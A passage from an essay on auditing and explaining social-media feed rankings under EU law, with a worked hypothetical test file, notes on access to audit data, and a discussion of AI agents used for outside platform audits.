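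Those gaps are small, given that the scores rest on the researchers' judgement. Sovrano and colleagues started from estimates by ChatGPT and revised all of them. They checked that moderate changes to the legal weights would not alter the order, but reported no such check for the ratings. They also gave exact SHAP full marks for identifying only the signals that matter and missing none. This is hard to reconcile with Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, in which SHAP did little better than chance at detecting whether a model depended on a signal. Sovrano and colleagues warn that their scores are not proof of compliance.

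Fresz and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in 2024, finding that each area of law calls for different properties and that current methods do not fully meet the requirements, especially on correctness. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts SHAP charts and other explanations of a refused loan. They received nine completed questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The experts cared most about whether an explanation would help the customer exercise legal rights.

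Nine experts cannot settle the law, but their objection matters because a score for the method leaves out who the explanation is for. The same SHAP values could satisfy an auditor and be useless to a customer. Sovrano and colleagues partly accept this, as they suggest keeping SHAP results in the technical file and giving users simpler rules. Neither their study nor State and colleagues' study covers mechanistic explanations or the DSA. For a platform's notice, it makes more sense to start with the sentence the company wants to publish and choose methods that could prove it wrong.

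### A sample file for one claim

In a hypothetical example, a social network's notice states that "accounts you follow matter most". Its engineers turn this into a prediction that, across 10,000 feeds, neutralising the follow signal will replace more of the top ten posts than neutralising any other signal.

They define each term in writing before looking at any results. To neutralise a signal, they replace its real value with one from a randomly chosen viewer and post. They do this at every stage, including when candidates are gathered, because the DSA's definition covers the whole system. A top-ten place counts as changed only if its post drops out of the top ten, so a swap between second and third place doesn't count. They pick users at random and then one feed per user, so that heavy users don't dominate the sample.

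*Doing Audits Right* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) points out that the audit rules require auditors to justify their sample size. If the number of changed places typically varies by 2.5 from feed to feed, an average over 10,000 feeds is accurate to within about 0.05. With 100 feeds, the margin would be 0.5, which is enough to detect a large gap but not a small one. The company would need extra samples for groups that a random draw may barely include, such as new users or minors.

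Neutralising reply history changes four of the top ten places on average. Neutralising follows changes two, and recency one. The claim is false.

The engineers could simply reverse the order in the notice, but they also want to know why the prediction failed. The model might be using replies to work out whom a viewer follows, which would make the follow signal look weaker than it is. They also run an attribution method on the same feeds. It ranks reply history first as well, and much of its share comes from authors whom the viewer does not follow. An analyst then searches the model's internal state and finds a learned feature that is active for people with whom the viewer has recently exchanged messages in the comments. The team runs more tests:

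| What the engineers change | Top ten places changed, on average |
|---|---|
| Neutralise replies and follows together | 5.8 |
| Switch off the learned feature | 3.1 |
| Switch off random learned features | 0.2 |
| Neutralise only replies from the past 30 days | 3.8 |
| Neutralise only older replies | 0.3 |
| Cut the scoring weight of a reply to that of a like, then neutralise reply history | 1.5 |

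Neutralising both signals changes 5.8 places, close to the sum of their separate effects. If each signal were standing in for the other, the change would be far more than six places, so there is little sign of this. Switching off the learned feature accounts for most of the effect of replies, while switching off random features does almost nothing. The feature also appears to respond more strongly to recent exchanges, which leads to a new prediction that old replies hardly count. The engineers confirm this without relying on anyone's interpretation of the feature.

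The last row bears on the reason for the ranking. Replies to an author matter so much partly because they help the model predict another reply, and the company has set a high scoring weight for replies. With a lower weight, reply history changes only 1.5 places compared with the feed under that same weight. The company can now publish a better description:

"Across all our users, the most important factor is whether you have replied to the author in the past month, even if you don't follow them. Whether you follow the author comes next, then how new the post is. Recent replies matter most, largely because we count a likely reply as worth ten likes."

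In this example, the mechanistic work supplied the clue about the past month, but the simpler tests were enough to show that the original sentence was wrong. An engineer who knew the product well might have thought to test old and new replies separately.

The file has to record the model version, the scoring weights, the switches, any experimental settings and the candidate posts for each feed. It should also contain the code for drawing the sample, the predictions in their original wording and the tests that failed. Otherwise the company could try twenty definitions of "matter most" and report only the one it liked.

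The auditor first reruns the original test, then draws a new sample and tries another way to neutralise a signal, such as setting every follow to "no". If follows now come first, the notice should present the two criteria together instead of ranking them. The company can automate the first three tests and repeat them whenever it retrains the model. It needs to repeat the internal analysis only if the order changes or if it describes the learned feature to the public.

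### Who could see the file?

Most of the file would not need to be secret, but the sampled feeds contain personal data and the model is commercially valuable. A workable division might be:

| Part of the file | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| The public sentence, average results and scoring weights | Everyone |
| The definitions and test code | Auditors, regulators and researchers, and everyone else where publication would not help spammers |
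| The sampled feeds | Auditors and regulators, and vetted researchers if they are studying a systemic risk |
| The model and the learned feature | Auditors and regulators on the company's machines, or an expert whom a court appoints |

Outside researchers could still check part of the result by using copied accounts, as Kaplan and colleagues did. They could have one account reply to an author and compare its feed with that of an account that did not. They would not reproduce the figure of four changed places, because they could not hide a signal from the whole system. But if replying had no visible effect in hundreds of trials, the company would need to explain the discrepancy.

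### Do AI agents make this cheaper?

AI agents make outside tests cheaper because one program can simulate hundreds of users. The best available cost figure comes from a different kind of audit. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) describes agents that checked how data brokers handle people's requests for their own data. The agents finished 81% of the tasks at an average cost of about $0.52 per broker, so people would need to finish about one in five. The paper recommends using such agents to identify which cases need a closer look.

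Testing a feed takes longer than testing a form. On X, Morosini and colleagues scheduled eight sessions of about ten minutes a day for every account, and their software queried GPT-4o about each post. They also had to give accounts matching internet addresses, imitate human pauses and recover accounts that X had locked. Much of this work served to avoid detection. Regulators could make that part unnecessary by requiring platforms to allow a standard group of test accounts, although a platform that recognised those accounts could treat them differently.

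AutoLike (Le, 2025) trains an agent through reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, to find the interactions that lead TikTok to serve more of a chosen topic. A regulator could use it to search for harmful sequences of videos before a teenager comes across them. Finding one would show that such a sequence is possible, but not how often real teenagers see it.

Inside the company, the sample file would take about 100,000 ranking runs, a small number for a service with 45 million users. Staff time is likely to cost more than the runs, though agents could save some of it by writing the test code, running the variations and suggesting names for learned features. People would still have to check the names and labels. The language model that Kaplan and colleagues used missed about a fifth of cooking videos, even though recognising them is a simpler task.
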